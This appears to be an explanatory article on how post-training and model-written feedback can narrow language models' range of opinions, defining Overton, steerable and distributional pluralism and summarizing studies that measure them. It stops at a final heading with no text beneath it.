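# Default stances, perspective coverage and steerability: three ways a language model can lose diversity of opinion

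## How does a language model come to express opinions, and what is model-written feedback?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one word or word fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. People use these programs as assistants and sometimes ask them questions that have no agreed answer. A model expresses an opinion when it takes a position on such a question, whether or not it has beliefs. Its diversity of opinion is the range of positions it takes, or can take on request. Training can narrow that range, and much of the training material that once came from people now comes from other language models.

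The question "Should immigration be reduced?" can serve as a running example. Reasonable people answer yes, no, only some kinds, or only until there is more housing, and their arguments concern wages, culture, law and humanitarian duty.

### From predicted text to an assistant

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, and its only task is to predict that text. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his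 two terms and stops.

A base model is trained on text by a vast number of authors, so it can continue a text in many voices. After the heading of a restrictionist party's manifesto, the likely next sentence is an argument for less immigration, while after a refugee charity's letterhead it is probably an argument for the opposite. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a common hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to simulate speakers because values and style persist across one speaker's documents, so inferring who is speaking helps the model predict the text.

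Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Marks and colleagues (2026), as summarized in *Story Imprinting* (2026), propose that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* presents a related view, in which the Assistant is a composite of fragments from many speakers and inherits its values from them. Both views are still hypotheses, though experiments in *Story Imprinting* add some support. When models were fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant showed those characters' traits, even though the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant.

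The classic post-training sequence dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect demonstrations, or prompts paired with good answers, and train the model to predict those answers. If every demonstration on a political topic presents both sides, the model learns to present both sides. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that good answers are expensive to write and that there is rarely one correct text that captures qualities like tone or harmlessness. Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

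Developers next collect preference labels by showing annotators two answers to the same prompt and having them mark the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma", and the preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and includes advice to check a recent source. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores any answer to any prompt. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number.

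The standard statistical model behind this training, the Bradley-Terry model, uses the difference between two answers' scores to calculate the probability that an annotator prefers one over the other. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. An answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. When two answers express different views on immigration, the difference between their scores is the reward gap, which can exist even if nobody meant to grade the views.

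Disagreement among annotators can be lost at this stage. Suppose ten people compare an answer that favours lower immigration with one that opposes it, and six pick the latter. Training the reward model only on the majority's choice discards the split, while training it on the percentages preserves it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right choice depends on the annotators' role. They may be extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, providing evidence about facts or community opinion, or deciding with authority as representatives of the public. Developers seldom specify which of these roles they intend.

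In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and strong optimization can push the model towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, normally the fine-tuned one. The weight on this penalty partly determines how much a given difference in reward changes the mix of answers.

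Direct preference optimization (DPO), which became popular in late 2023, skips the separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, making each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, again with the starting model as the reference point. For mathematics and code, developers now add reinforcement learning with automatic checks of correctness. No such check exists for the immigration question, so its training signal has to come from the judgment of a person or a model.

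### Where a model takes a person's place

Model-written feedback is training signal that a model produces instead of a person. It enters the sequence at three places.

A model can write the demonstrations. Developers send prompts to a stronger "teacher" model, filter its answers and fine-tune their own model on what remains. If the teacher answers the immigration question with a careful survey of arguments, their model learns to produce such surveys too.

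A model can also critique and revise answers under written principles. This is half of Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. As Lambert describes it, people write a list of principles, called the constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it under a principle sampled from the list, such as one about whether the answer encourages violence, and rewrites it. The model then repeats these steps with other principles. Developers keep the original prompt and the last revision as a demonstration. A principle about violence would probably leave a one-sided draft on immigration unchanged, while a principle of even-handedness would turn it into a balanced one.

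In the other half of Constitutional AI, a model, instead of a person, compares the answers. It reads a prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and some of the principles, then picks the better answer. Early versions checked whether the letter A or B had the higher probability as the next word; later ones usually have the model write out its reasoning first. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human labels. This method is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, though the term no longer implies a constitution. Any model that scores or compares answers, whether a prompted language model or a trained reward model, is called a judge model.

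Much of the appeal of model-written feedback is its price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but bias repeats across them, so a small bias in the model that writes the labels could matter for contested questions.

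### How common it is in 2025 and 2026

The three substitutions have not spread equally. Lambert judges that synthetic data has "largely won" for demonstrations, with exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. He calls the picture mixed for preference labels. AI feedback has become a default method in the published literature, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and disclose little about how much of each they use. The spread of critique and revision under a constitution is harder to measure. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, and the technique has influenced data filtering generally, but Lambert finds few extensions with documented gains in training recipes. One recent method that builds on Constitutional AI, *Open Character Training* (2025), starts from hand-written constitutions for eleven personas, then generates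 preference pairs and introspective texts to train each persona into a small open model.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the best view of a whole training recipe. The institute released its training data along with the models. The "Think" version, which writes out reasoning before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated much of this text, and DeepSeek R1 answered the ordinary chat and safety prompts.

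The immigration question could enter that recipe through WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations that provides many of the prompts. DeepSeek R1 would then write the example answer. The developers also run several filters, one of which discards examples whose reasoning shows an excess of "Chinese political values", so they evidently expected a teacher model's politics to carry over to its student.

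For each of the 200,000 prompts in the preference stage, the recipe takes one answer from Qwen3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and marks the larger model's answer as better without a judge comparing them. In a test on a development model, further fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the contrast between the two models' answers raised it to 72.9. The rule makes sense for reasoning skill, but it applies regardless of what the answers say. If the larger model usually hedges on immigration and the smaller one usually takes a side, the training favors hedging.

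The last stage uses Qwen3 32B again, as a judge that scores open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1. The WildChat data for this stage includes political debates. The developers also dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model and reported that this caused neither instability nor over-optimization. In this training process, people write the prompts, design the filters and test the finished checkpoints, but they don't write answers about immigration or choose between two such answers.

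*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Amazon recipe for which the team commissioned no new human annotation. They assembled 9 million demonstrations from 17 public datasets, several of which contain many model-written answers. The final stage used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference comparisons, but left the preference labels out of the training and had an open reward model score new answers. Human judgment still influenced those scores indirectly, because the reward model belongs to the series in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used human supervision, and language-model judges guided by it, to curate 26 million preference pairs.

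*Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes how the developers trained them on controversial topics. They gave a judge model, Qwen3-32B, the eleven articles of a "Swiss AI Charter" and told it to rate each answer from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining. They scored each answer by averaging the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. The judge then ranked the five best answers by comparing them in pairs, and the developers trained on the results. They also surveyed the public about the charter, and on average 97.3% of non-neutral responses agreed that chatbots should follow its principles.

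That is a real attempt to give the judge a public mandate, and in Coyne's terms it comes closer to authority than most pipelines do. But the respondents approved general statements about respect, harm and human agency. They did not see how Qwen3-32B would apply those statements to two answers about immigration, and people who share a principle often disagree about how to apply it.

### What "less diverse" can mean

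Many researchers report that post-training makes a model less diverse. This covers several different findings, and one kind of diversity can rise while another falls in the same model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 checkpoints and measured their variety in several ways. On creative-writing prompts, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

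Opinions are even harder to infer from such scores. On prompts from PRISM, the Think model's answers varied 78% less in meaning than the base model's, yet a classifier that detects logical conflict found that, on balance, they contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether those contradictions reflected a real range of stances or incoherence.

Suppose a model is asked a hundred times whether immigration should be reduced. Before post-training, 40 answers argue for a reduction, 35 argue against one, and the other 25 drift off topic. Afterwards, all hundred decline to take a side and lay out the main arguments for both. The model has lost nearly all the variety in its positions, because it now has one default stance, neutrality, where it used to have at least two. But a reader now finds more of the reasonable views in a single answer. The hundred answers don't show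 whether the model could still write a convincing speech for a restrictionist candidate if a user asked for one, or would produce a caricature. The research literature calls matching a population's spread of answers distributional pluralism, presenting all the reasonable answers Overton pluralism, and faithfully adopting a requested position steerable pluralism. A model can lose any one of these while keeping the others.

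## What are the three kinds of loss, and how do they differ?

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed and formally defined the terms Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. They wanted researchers to state which kind they meant and measure it. Many later studies use these terms, but some apply them to different quantities, so the original definitions matter.

### The formal definitions

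The definitions concern a model M, a query x and a possible answer y. Some queries have a correct answer, one that people can verify conclusively or that the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add further restrictions, for example for safety. "Immigration should be reduced" and "immigration should not be reduced" are both reasonable answers, because many people agree with each.

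The Overton window, W(x), is the set of all reasonable answers to x. Political scientists use the phrase for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time, and Sorensen and colleagues extend it to any question. A set of responses is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in the window, and a single response qualifies if it synthesizes all the answers in the window. A model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), which means it must include every reasonable answer and leave out the unreasonable ones.

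Steerable pluralism is defined relative to a set A of steering attributes, which are the perspectives a model should be able to reflect, such as a culture, a school of political thought or a particular value. A response faithfully reflects an attribute if it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if it can respond faithfully to any query given any attribute in A. If A contains both restrictionist and pro-immigration outlooks, the model has to be able to answer the immigration question from either. Someone has to decide what belongs in A, and a model that refuses to voice an excluded perspective, such as a hateful one, still meets the definition.

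A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group of people if it is as likely to give each response as the group is. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that expresses an opinion 70% of the time when 70% of a population holds it. The same applies to harmful opinions, unless developers first limit the model to reasonable ones.

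Sorensen and colleagues warn that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition, because Overton pluralism can conflict with distributional pluralism. For example, most people who answer the immigration question give their own view without surveying the alternatives, so a model that always surveys them gives an answer that few people in the population would give.

### Where the definitions and the losses come apart

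Perspective coverage is close to Overton pluralism, but it is a matter of degree. A model that presents two of three reasonable views fails the test M(x) = W(x), but its coverage is 2/3. Deciding which views belong in the window is harder, because the definition sets no threshold for a "significant" share of the population. Suppose 50% of people hold view A, 30% hold B and 20% hold C. With a threshold of 10%, all three views are in the window, so a model that only presents A has a coverage of 1/3. With a threshold of 25%, C drops out of the window, and the same model has a coverage of 1/2.

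A generous threshold can produce false balance, in which a fringe position looks as credible as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models could report how much support each answer has, but say that models at the time did this poorly. Ziems and colleagues have the opposite worry, that any limit on acceptable views may silence marginalized views outside it.

Steerability also matches its formal counterpart fairly well, but "consistent with" is a weak test of fidelity. A crude caricature of a restrictionist is arguably consistent with restrictionism, although few restrictionists would accept it as their view. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering toward broad attributes can produce such stereotypes. Fidelity is also harder to test when the attribute is a group of people. No single answer faithfully represents the view of a Texan, for example, because Texans disagree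 about immigration. A fair test needs a list of the views Texans hold, or the share of Texans who hold each.

The loosest match is between a narrow default and a loss of distributional pluralism. We can identify a narrow default, such as the hundred neutral answers imagined earlier, from the model's answers alone, but measuring distributional pluralism requires choosing a population to compare them with. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists candidates including global users, local communities, experts and historically marginalized groups, and notes that opinions in any of them change over time. A narrow default may even be the right one, because a concentrated set of answers represents a population well when its members strongly agree, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

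A default can also move without narrowing. For example, a model might give views A, B and C in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers before further training, and in 20%, 30% and 50% afterward. Its answers would be just as varied, but they would favor C instead of A.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, provide a real case of a default that moved while steerability appears to have grown. They had models write short essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, both without a role and in eight extreme ideological roles. The test places respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers then calculated how much of the map formed by these two scales each model's positions covered.

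GPT-4's default position was close to the center, at -0.6 on the economic scale and -0.5 on the social scale, while GPT-5-mini's was well into the left-libertarian quarter, at -6.2 and -6.3. Yet when given roles, GPT-5-mini would cover more of the map than GPT-4, 62.5% compared with 45.1%. The default alone is a poor guide to this area. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had identical default coordinates, but their areas were 0.3% and 51.4%.

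Azzopardi and Moshfeghi call this area the model's Overton window. In the 2024 terminology it is closer to steerability, because it depends on what a model will argue when instructed. They ran almost every model at its least random setting, so their results don't show how much the default answers would vary over many attempts. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) draws on this work to argue that evaluations should separately score a model's central position, the span of its outputs and its coverage of viewpoints.

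### Coverage within one answer and across many

The definition of Overton pluralism allows for either a set of responses or one response that combines them, and researchers have measured both. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure the share of viewpoints that a single answer represents. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) look across many answers. For each book in a set, they took 1,000 human reviews and grouped sentences that made a similar point into clusters. They then had a model write many reviews of the same book and checked how many of the clusters it reached, and whether it reached them as often as human reviewers did. Some combinations of model and prompt came close to reaching every cluster, but they made the rarer points less often than human reviewers did.

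*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) also measures coverage across answers, but calls its subject distributional pluralism. It turns each text into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A human response counts as covered if at least one model output falls within a set distance of it.

In the paper's worked example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Three of the four human responses have a match, so coverage is 3/4. This measure counts each person's response separately. If the two lasso responses counted as one idea, the model would have covered two of three ideas. The method therefore gives common ideas extra weight, but it does not check whether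 the model produces them in the right proportions.

The two senses of coverage can change in opposite directions, with a single answer presenting more of the debate while repeated answers add less. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about controversial topics. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4 label each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its five answers to a question more often took the same stance.

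Lake and colleagues described this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism, but they established only part of that by the formal definitions. They showed that variety across answers fell. They did not compare the answers with the opinions of any population, so the base model's split between yes and no may not have matched any population's.

Which kind of loss matters depends on who is reading. Someone who asks a model about immigration only once sees one answer. If the model gives a million users one view each, the replies may together cover all the reasonable views, but every user has read a one-sided reply. If it instead gives everyone the same survey of arguments, each user is better informed about the debate, although they have all read the same thing.

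### A parallel set of terms

The 2024 definitions mainly concern values and opinions. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three related properties for any task with many valid outputs, such as writing a poem or drawing random numbers.

In-context steerability is a model's ability to change its output probabilities in response to new information in the prompt. In one kind of test, a model reads some of a person's survey answers and predicts the next one. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better. A probability of 50% scores 0.69, and 10% scores 2.30. Inferring from a person's other answers that they probably hold view C, without becoming too sure of it, is a different skill from obeying an instruction to argue for C. Sorensen and colleagues (2025) distinguish in-context steerability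 from the more familiar use of examples, such as a few sample translations, to get a model to use an ability it already has.

Valid output coverage is the range of acceptable outputs that a model reaches over repeated attempts. The researchers generated 100 outputs per prompt, discarded the invalid ones and counted how many different ones remained. If 80 were valid but only 20 of those were distinct, the "yield" would be 20. They used tasks where a program could check validity, and they treated outputs with identical text as duplicates. Opinions would need a subtler comparison, because this method would count two wordings of the same argument as two views. Valid output coverage corresponds to coverage across answers, and nothing in the 2025 trio corresponds to coverage within one answer.

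The paper also uses "coverage" to mean the total probability that a model assigns to the valid options in a multiple-choice question. A model that always chose the same valid option would score 100% on that measure.

Distributional alignment is the closest of the three to its 2024 counterpart. It means matching a target set of probabilities, which can come from a population's opinions or from a non-opinion source, such as draws from an urn of colored balls.

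### Four models and one question

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose that 50% of a population thinks immigration should be reduced (view A), 30% thinks it should not (view B), and 20% thinks it should be reduced only until there is more housing (view C). All three views are reasonable. Four models answer the question many times without instructions, and then each is asked to argue for A, for B and for C.

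The distance from the population in the table is the total variation distance, which Wu and Bodhwani give as one standard measure:

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) is the share of people who hold view y, and Q(y) is the share of the model's answers that state it. A model that always answers A has a distance of ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5, so half its answers would have to change to match the population. Steering success is the average rate at which the model argues for the view the user requested.

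| Model | Behavior | Distance from population | Coverage within one answer | Coverage across answers | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always answers A, but argues for any view on request | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| 2 | Lists all three views; can argue for A or B alone, but not for C | Undefined | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | States one view at a time in the population's proportions and ignores instructions | 0 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
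| 4 | Always answers A, whatever the user asks | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Without instructions, Models 1 and 4 are indistinguishable, so a study that samples only default answers would report the same loss for both.

Model 3 matches the population's opinions perfectly, but it can't reliably help a user write a speech for a particular side. Its steering success of 1/3 is luck, because it sometimes states the view the user wanted. Model 4 gets the same score because it always answers A, which is correct when the user asks for A. Neither model responds to the request, so a test of steering needs to compare a model's answers with what it would have said without the request.

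Model 2 has the best coverage within one answer, but a user who holds view C could not get a speech from it, while a restrictionist and an opponent of restriction each could. Its distance from the population is undefined because it takes no stance, so there are no shares of A, B and C to compare. A researcher could add a "no position" category to get a number. If nobody in the population chose that category, Model 2's distance would be 1, the worst possible score, even though it presents every view people hold.

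A given distance doesn't determine coverage either. A model that stated A in 10% of its answers, B in 80% and C in 10% would have the same distance as Model 1, 0.5, and would cover all three views across its answers. A model can also omit a view even when the distance is small. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

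There are two exceptions, and each holds in only one direction. If every answer contains all the views, then many answers together also contain them. And a model that exactly matches a population will, given enough attempts, state every view that the population holds. Ten attempts may not be enough, since there is about an 11% chance that view C never appears in ten answers from Model 3. Neither result guarantees that the model can argue for a view when asked.

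### Whose judgments define success

All the scores in the table depend on the population. Suppose researchers compare the same models with a region where 90% of people hold view A and 5% hold each of the other views. Model 1, which always answers A, is now at a distance of 0.1 and Model 3 is at 0.4, so Model 1, which looked narrow before, is the closer match even though neither model has changed.

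In their October 2026 survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani propose that every claim about pluralism should specify an objective and a "human reference". The objective is Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism. The human reference is the people whose judgments define success, such as an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup like women over 60. Calling a model "distributionally pluralistic" is then incomplete. Adding that its answers match those of Japanese adults on a particular survey gives other researchers a claim they can check.

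A model can match one reference and still be far from another. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers. In one group 80% choose the first answer, and in the other 20% do. If a model asked to answer for each group swaps them, its overall split is still 50-50, like the population's. The overall distance is therefore zero, but the distance for each group is 0.6. On the immigration question, such a model could reproduce a national poll perfectly while swapping the opinions of rural residents and city dwellers.

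Dividing people into finer groups can make estimates of their opinions less reliable. A survey with enough women to estimate their views may include too few religious women over 60 to estimate theirs well, and researchers may then mistake sampling noise for a real difference of opinion.

For Overton pluralism, the human reference determines which views belong on the list. Wu and Bodhwani write O_H for the set of views that the chosen people support or consider defensible, and O_M for the set that the model presents. They then separate two quantities:

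Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

Coverage and validity have the same numerator, the number of views that people support and the model also presents. Coverage divides it by the number of views that people support, and validity divides it by the number that the model presents. Model 1 has perfect validity but a coverage of only 1/3. Coverage alone would reward a model for listing every position it could invent. If Model 2 added a fourth position that nobody holds, its coverage would stay at 3/3, but its validity would fall from 3/3 to 3/4.

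Experiments by Yang and colleagues show this tension. They measured coverage alongside an "in-boundary rate", the share of model outputs that land near some human response, which they used as a measure of validity. They raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.3 to 1.0. On a test of unusual uses for objects, average coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while the in-boundary rate fell from 0.97 to 0.92. A fresh sample of people scored about 0.9 on both measures, so the models fell short mainly in coverage. The experiments used small and medium-sized open models and tested creativity rather than opinion.

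Measuring steering also requires a comparison with human opinions if the user asks for a group's view. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how far the model is from the group's actual opinions before and after the instruction, then subtracting the second distance from the first. A positive result means the instruction moved the model towards the group.

Even by this measure, a stereotyped answer can look like an improvement. Suppose 20% of a group holds view A, 30% holds B and 50% holds C. Model 1 always answers A by default, which puts it at a distance of 0.8 from the group. If it always answered C when asked to speak for the group, the distance would fall to 0.5, but the model would still be attributing to everyone a view that half of them do not hold. Any report of the improvement therefore needs to include the remaining distance.

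Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the type of pluralism they studied and the human population they used as a reference, counting a paper more than once if it tested several combinations. Of the 38 entries, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only four Overton pluralism. All four Overton entries used an aggregate population. Under Wu and Bodhwani's criteria, no study had yet tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable.

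## How narrow are models' default answers on contested questions?

Researchers measure a model's default stance in two main ways. They can give it a survey question and record the probability it assigns to each option, or they can sample many free-form answers and classify each by the position it takes. They can compare either result with a population's answers to the same question. The two methods can give different results for the same model, because a model that picks an option when the format requires one may not take a side in a free-form answer.

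### Survey questions and answer probabilities

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It includes the American respondents' answers, sorted into 60 demographic groups. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each option's letter as the next word.

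One of the questions is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. In the paper's illustration, the model's log probabilities are -0.6 for "a great deal", -0.8 for "a fair amount" and below -13 for the other two options. Converting these to probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 55% for the first, 45% for the second and almost nothing for the other two. A single query therefore gives the whole stance distribution, which would otherwise take many sampled answers to estimate.

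The options on such a scale have an order, and total variation distance ignores it. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" would both get the worst possible distance, 1. Santurkar and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein distance (WD), which counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move to match the population's. For a question with N options,

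Alignment = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

and the final score is the average over all questions. With four options, the "fair amount" model is one step away and scores 2/3, while the "not at all" model is three steps away and scores 0.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" scores defaults and steerability separately. Each of the 60 demographic groups it covers was closer to overall US opinion than any model's default answers were. Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, matched the public less well than the base model davinci. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden with near certainty. They resembled the most common views among liberals and moderates but lacked the disagreement within those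 groups.

The researchers measured steerability for 22 demographic groups on 500 especially contentious questions. They named the group in the prompt in three different ways and kept whichever worked best for each question. Most models moved only modestly closer to the named group, and the gaps between groups remained. In a policy brief on the work, Santurkar and colleagues explain that a model that represents liberals better than conservatives by default will still do so after steering, even though it represents both better than before.

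### Base models and post-trained models

In the 2024 paper that defined the three kinds of pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues also tested how post-training changes models' default answers. They compared base models with post-trained versions on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of multinational survey questions, and on a 120-question personality test. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The table gives some of the distances between the models' answers and those of survey respondents in two countries.

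| Model | US, base | US, post-trained | Japan, base | Japan, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

In every comparison on the survey questions, post-trained models gave answers that were further from the population's than base models did, and their answers were more concentrated on a few options. The only exception in the experiment was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about this result because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, so the researchers could not confirm that the two they tested were a base model and a model trained from it.

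The base models also matched public opinion poorly. Sorensen and colleagues measured a distance of 0.26 between Japanese and American respondents, and every base model they tested was further than that from the Americans. Post-training seems to have widened an existing gap. The comparison can't show which part of post-training was responsible, or whether it mattered if people or models wrote the training data.

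### What the format does to the answer

In both experiments, the model had to answer by choosing a letter. Some of the feedback-trained models in OpinionQA chose the "refused" option only 1–2% of the time, even though their developers had encouraged them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. Santurkar and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to open-ended conversation.

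Later work supports that warning. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, which found that models' answers change when researchers replace a forced choice with an open question, and even when they reword a question without changing its meaning. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites two more studies. In one, Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. In the other, most models leaned left on political questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. The lean that researchers measure with one questionnaire therefore depends partly on the questionnaire itself.

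Free answers avoid the forced choice, but they must be classified. Timoneda had two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sort each answer by whether it took a position, stated one side as plain fact, or refused. The judges then scored the positions from 0 to 10. They agreed on 93.9% of classifications. A person checked a sample of 700, and 78% of the judges' scores were within one point of the person's. The agreement is decent, but a small difference between two models' average positions could still come from the judges' scoring.

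Refusals create a further problem because many studies count them as the midpoint of the scale. Timoneda points out that a model could average exactly 5, the midpoint, on abortion questions by refusing all of them, by always endorsing a compromise, or by giving liberals a pro-choice answer and conservatives a pro-life one. Only the model that always endorses a compromise holds a middle position.

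### Close to people where people agree

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They had a model rewrite each post to disguise its origin, since the tested models had probably seen the forum during training. They asked each model whether the behavior was acceptable and why, once for every person who had judged the dilemma. They then calculated the absolute difference between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the people's share.

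The GPT models differed from people by about 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small where nearly all the commenters agreed, and rose to about 34 points where they were almost evenly split. If commenters split 50-50, a gap of 34 points means the model gives one verdict 84% of the time. Even the best models often settled on a single verdict in these near-even cases, usually "acceptable".

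The good results on easy dilemmas are weak evidence that a model can reproduce a spread of opinion. When people all agree, a model can match them by giving their verdict every time, so only dilemmas that divide people test this ability.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons for their verdicts than people did. Russo and colleagues used a classifier to extract the values mentioned in each explanation and grouped them into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the models drew on values common among people and mostly neglected the rarer ones. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

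The researchers then tried a remedy that needs no training. For each topic, such as family or work, they estimated how often people invoke each value. They drew random sets of values from that distribution and told the model to judge the dilemma in light of one set at a time. The average gap fell to 8 points, compared with 22 for the best earlier method, a panel of several models. In the most divided cases, it fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

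This suggests that the models could still reason from the neglected values but didn't do so by default. However, the value sets came from the same human comments used to score the models, so part of the improvement may have come from giving the models information about the people they were supposed to match. The models are also old, and the verdicts were a forced choice between two options.

### Refusals that disappear

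Triedman and Shmatikov built MillStone, a benchmark that tests how models' stances respond to arguments. It covers 107 debate questions from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They wrote six neutral versions of each question, asked each version 15 times, and required the model to choose one of two positions. They tested five models on all the questions and four more models on the ten questions where the first five disagreed most.

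When the prompt contained no arguments, models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue. The five fully tested models were nearly unanimous on 21 issues, but on 12 issues at least two models differed by more than 80 percentage points in how often they supported one side. Asking several models would therefore sometimes reveal a disagreement that asking any one of them repeatedly would not.

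Claude Opus 4 refused to choose in 83.3% of its answers on gun control and 74.4% on reparations for slavery, while the other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained it to do this. But the refusals almost disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even if it gave equally many for each side.

One possible reason balanced arguments make a model less neutral is that they make the prompt look like a request to evaluate documents rather than to give the model's own political views. Triedman and Shmatikov did not test this explanation. The result matters for assistants that search the web before they answer, because a search adds other people's arguments to the prompt. A model that is neutral when tested without such arguments may well take sides after a search.

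### Six assistants in 2026

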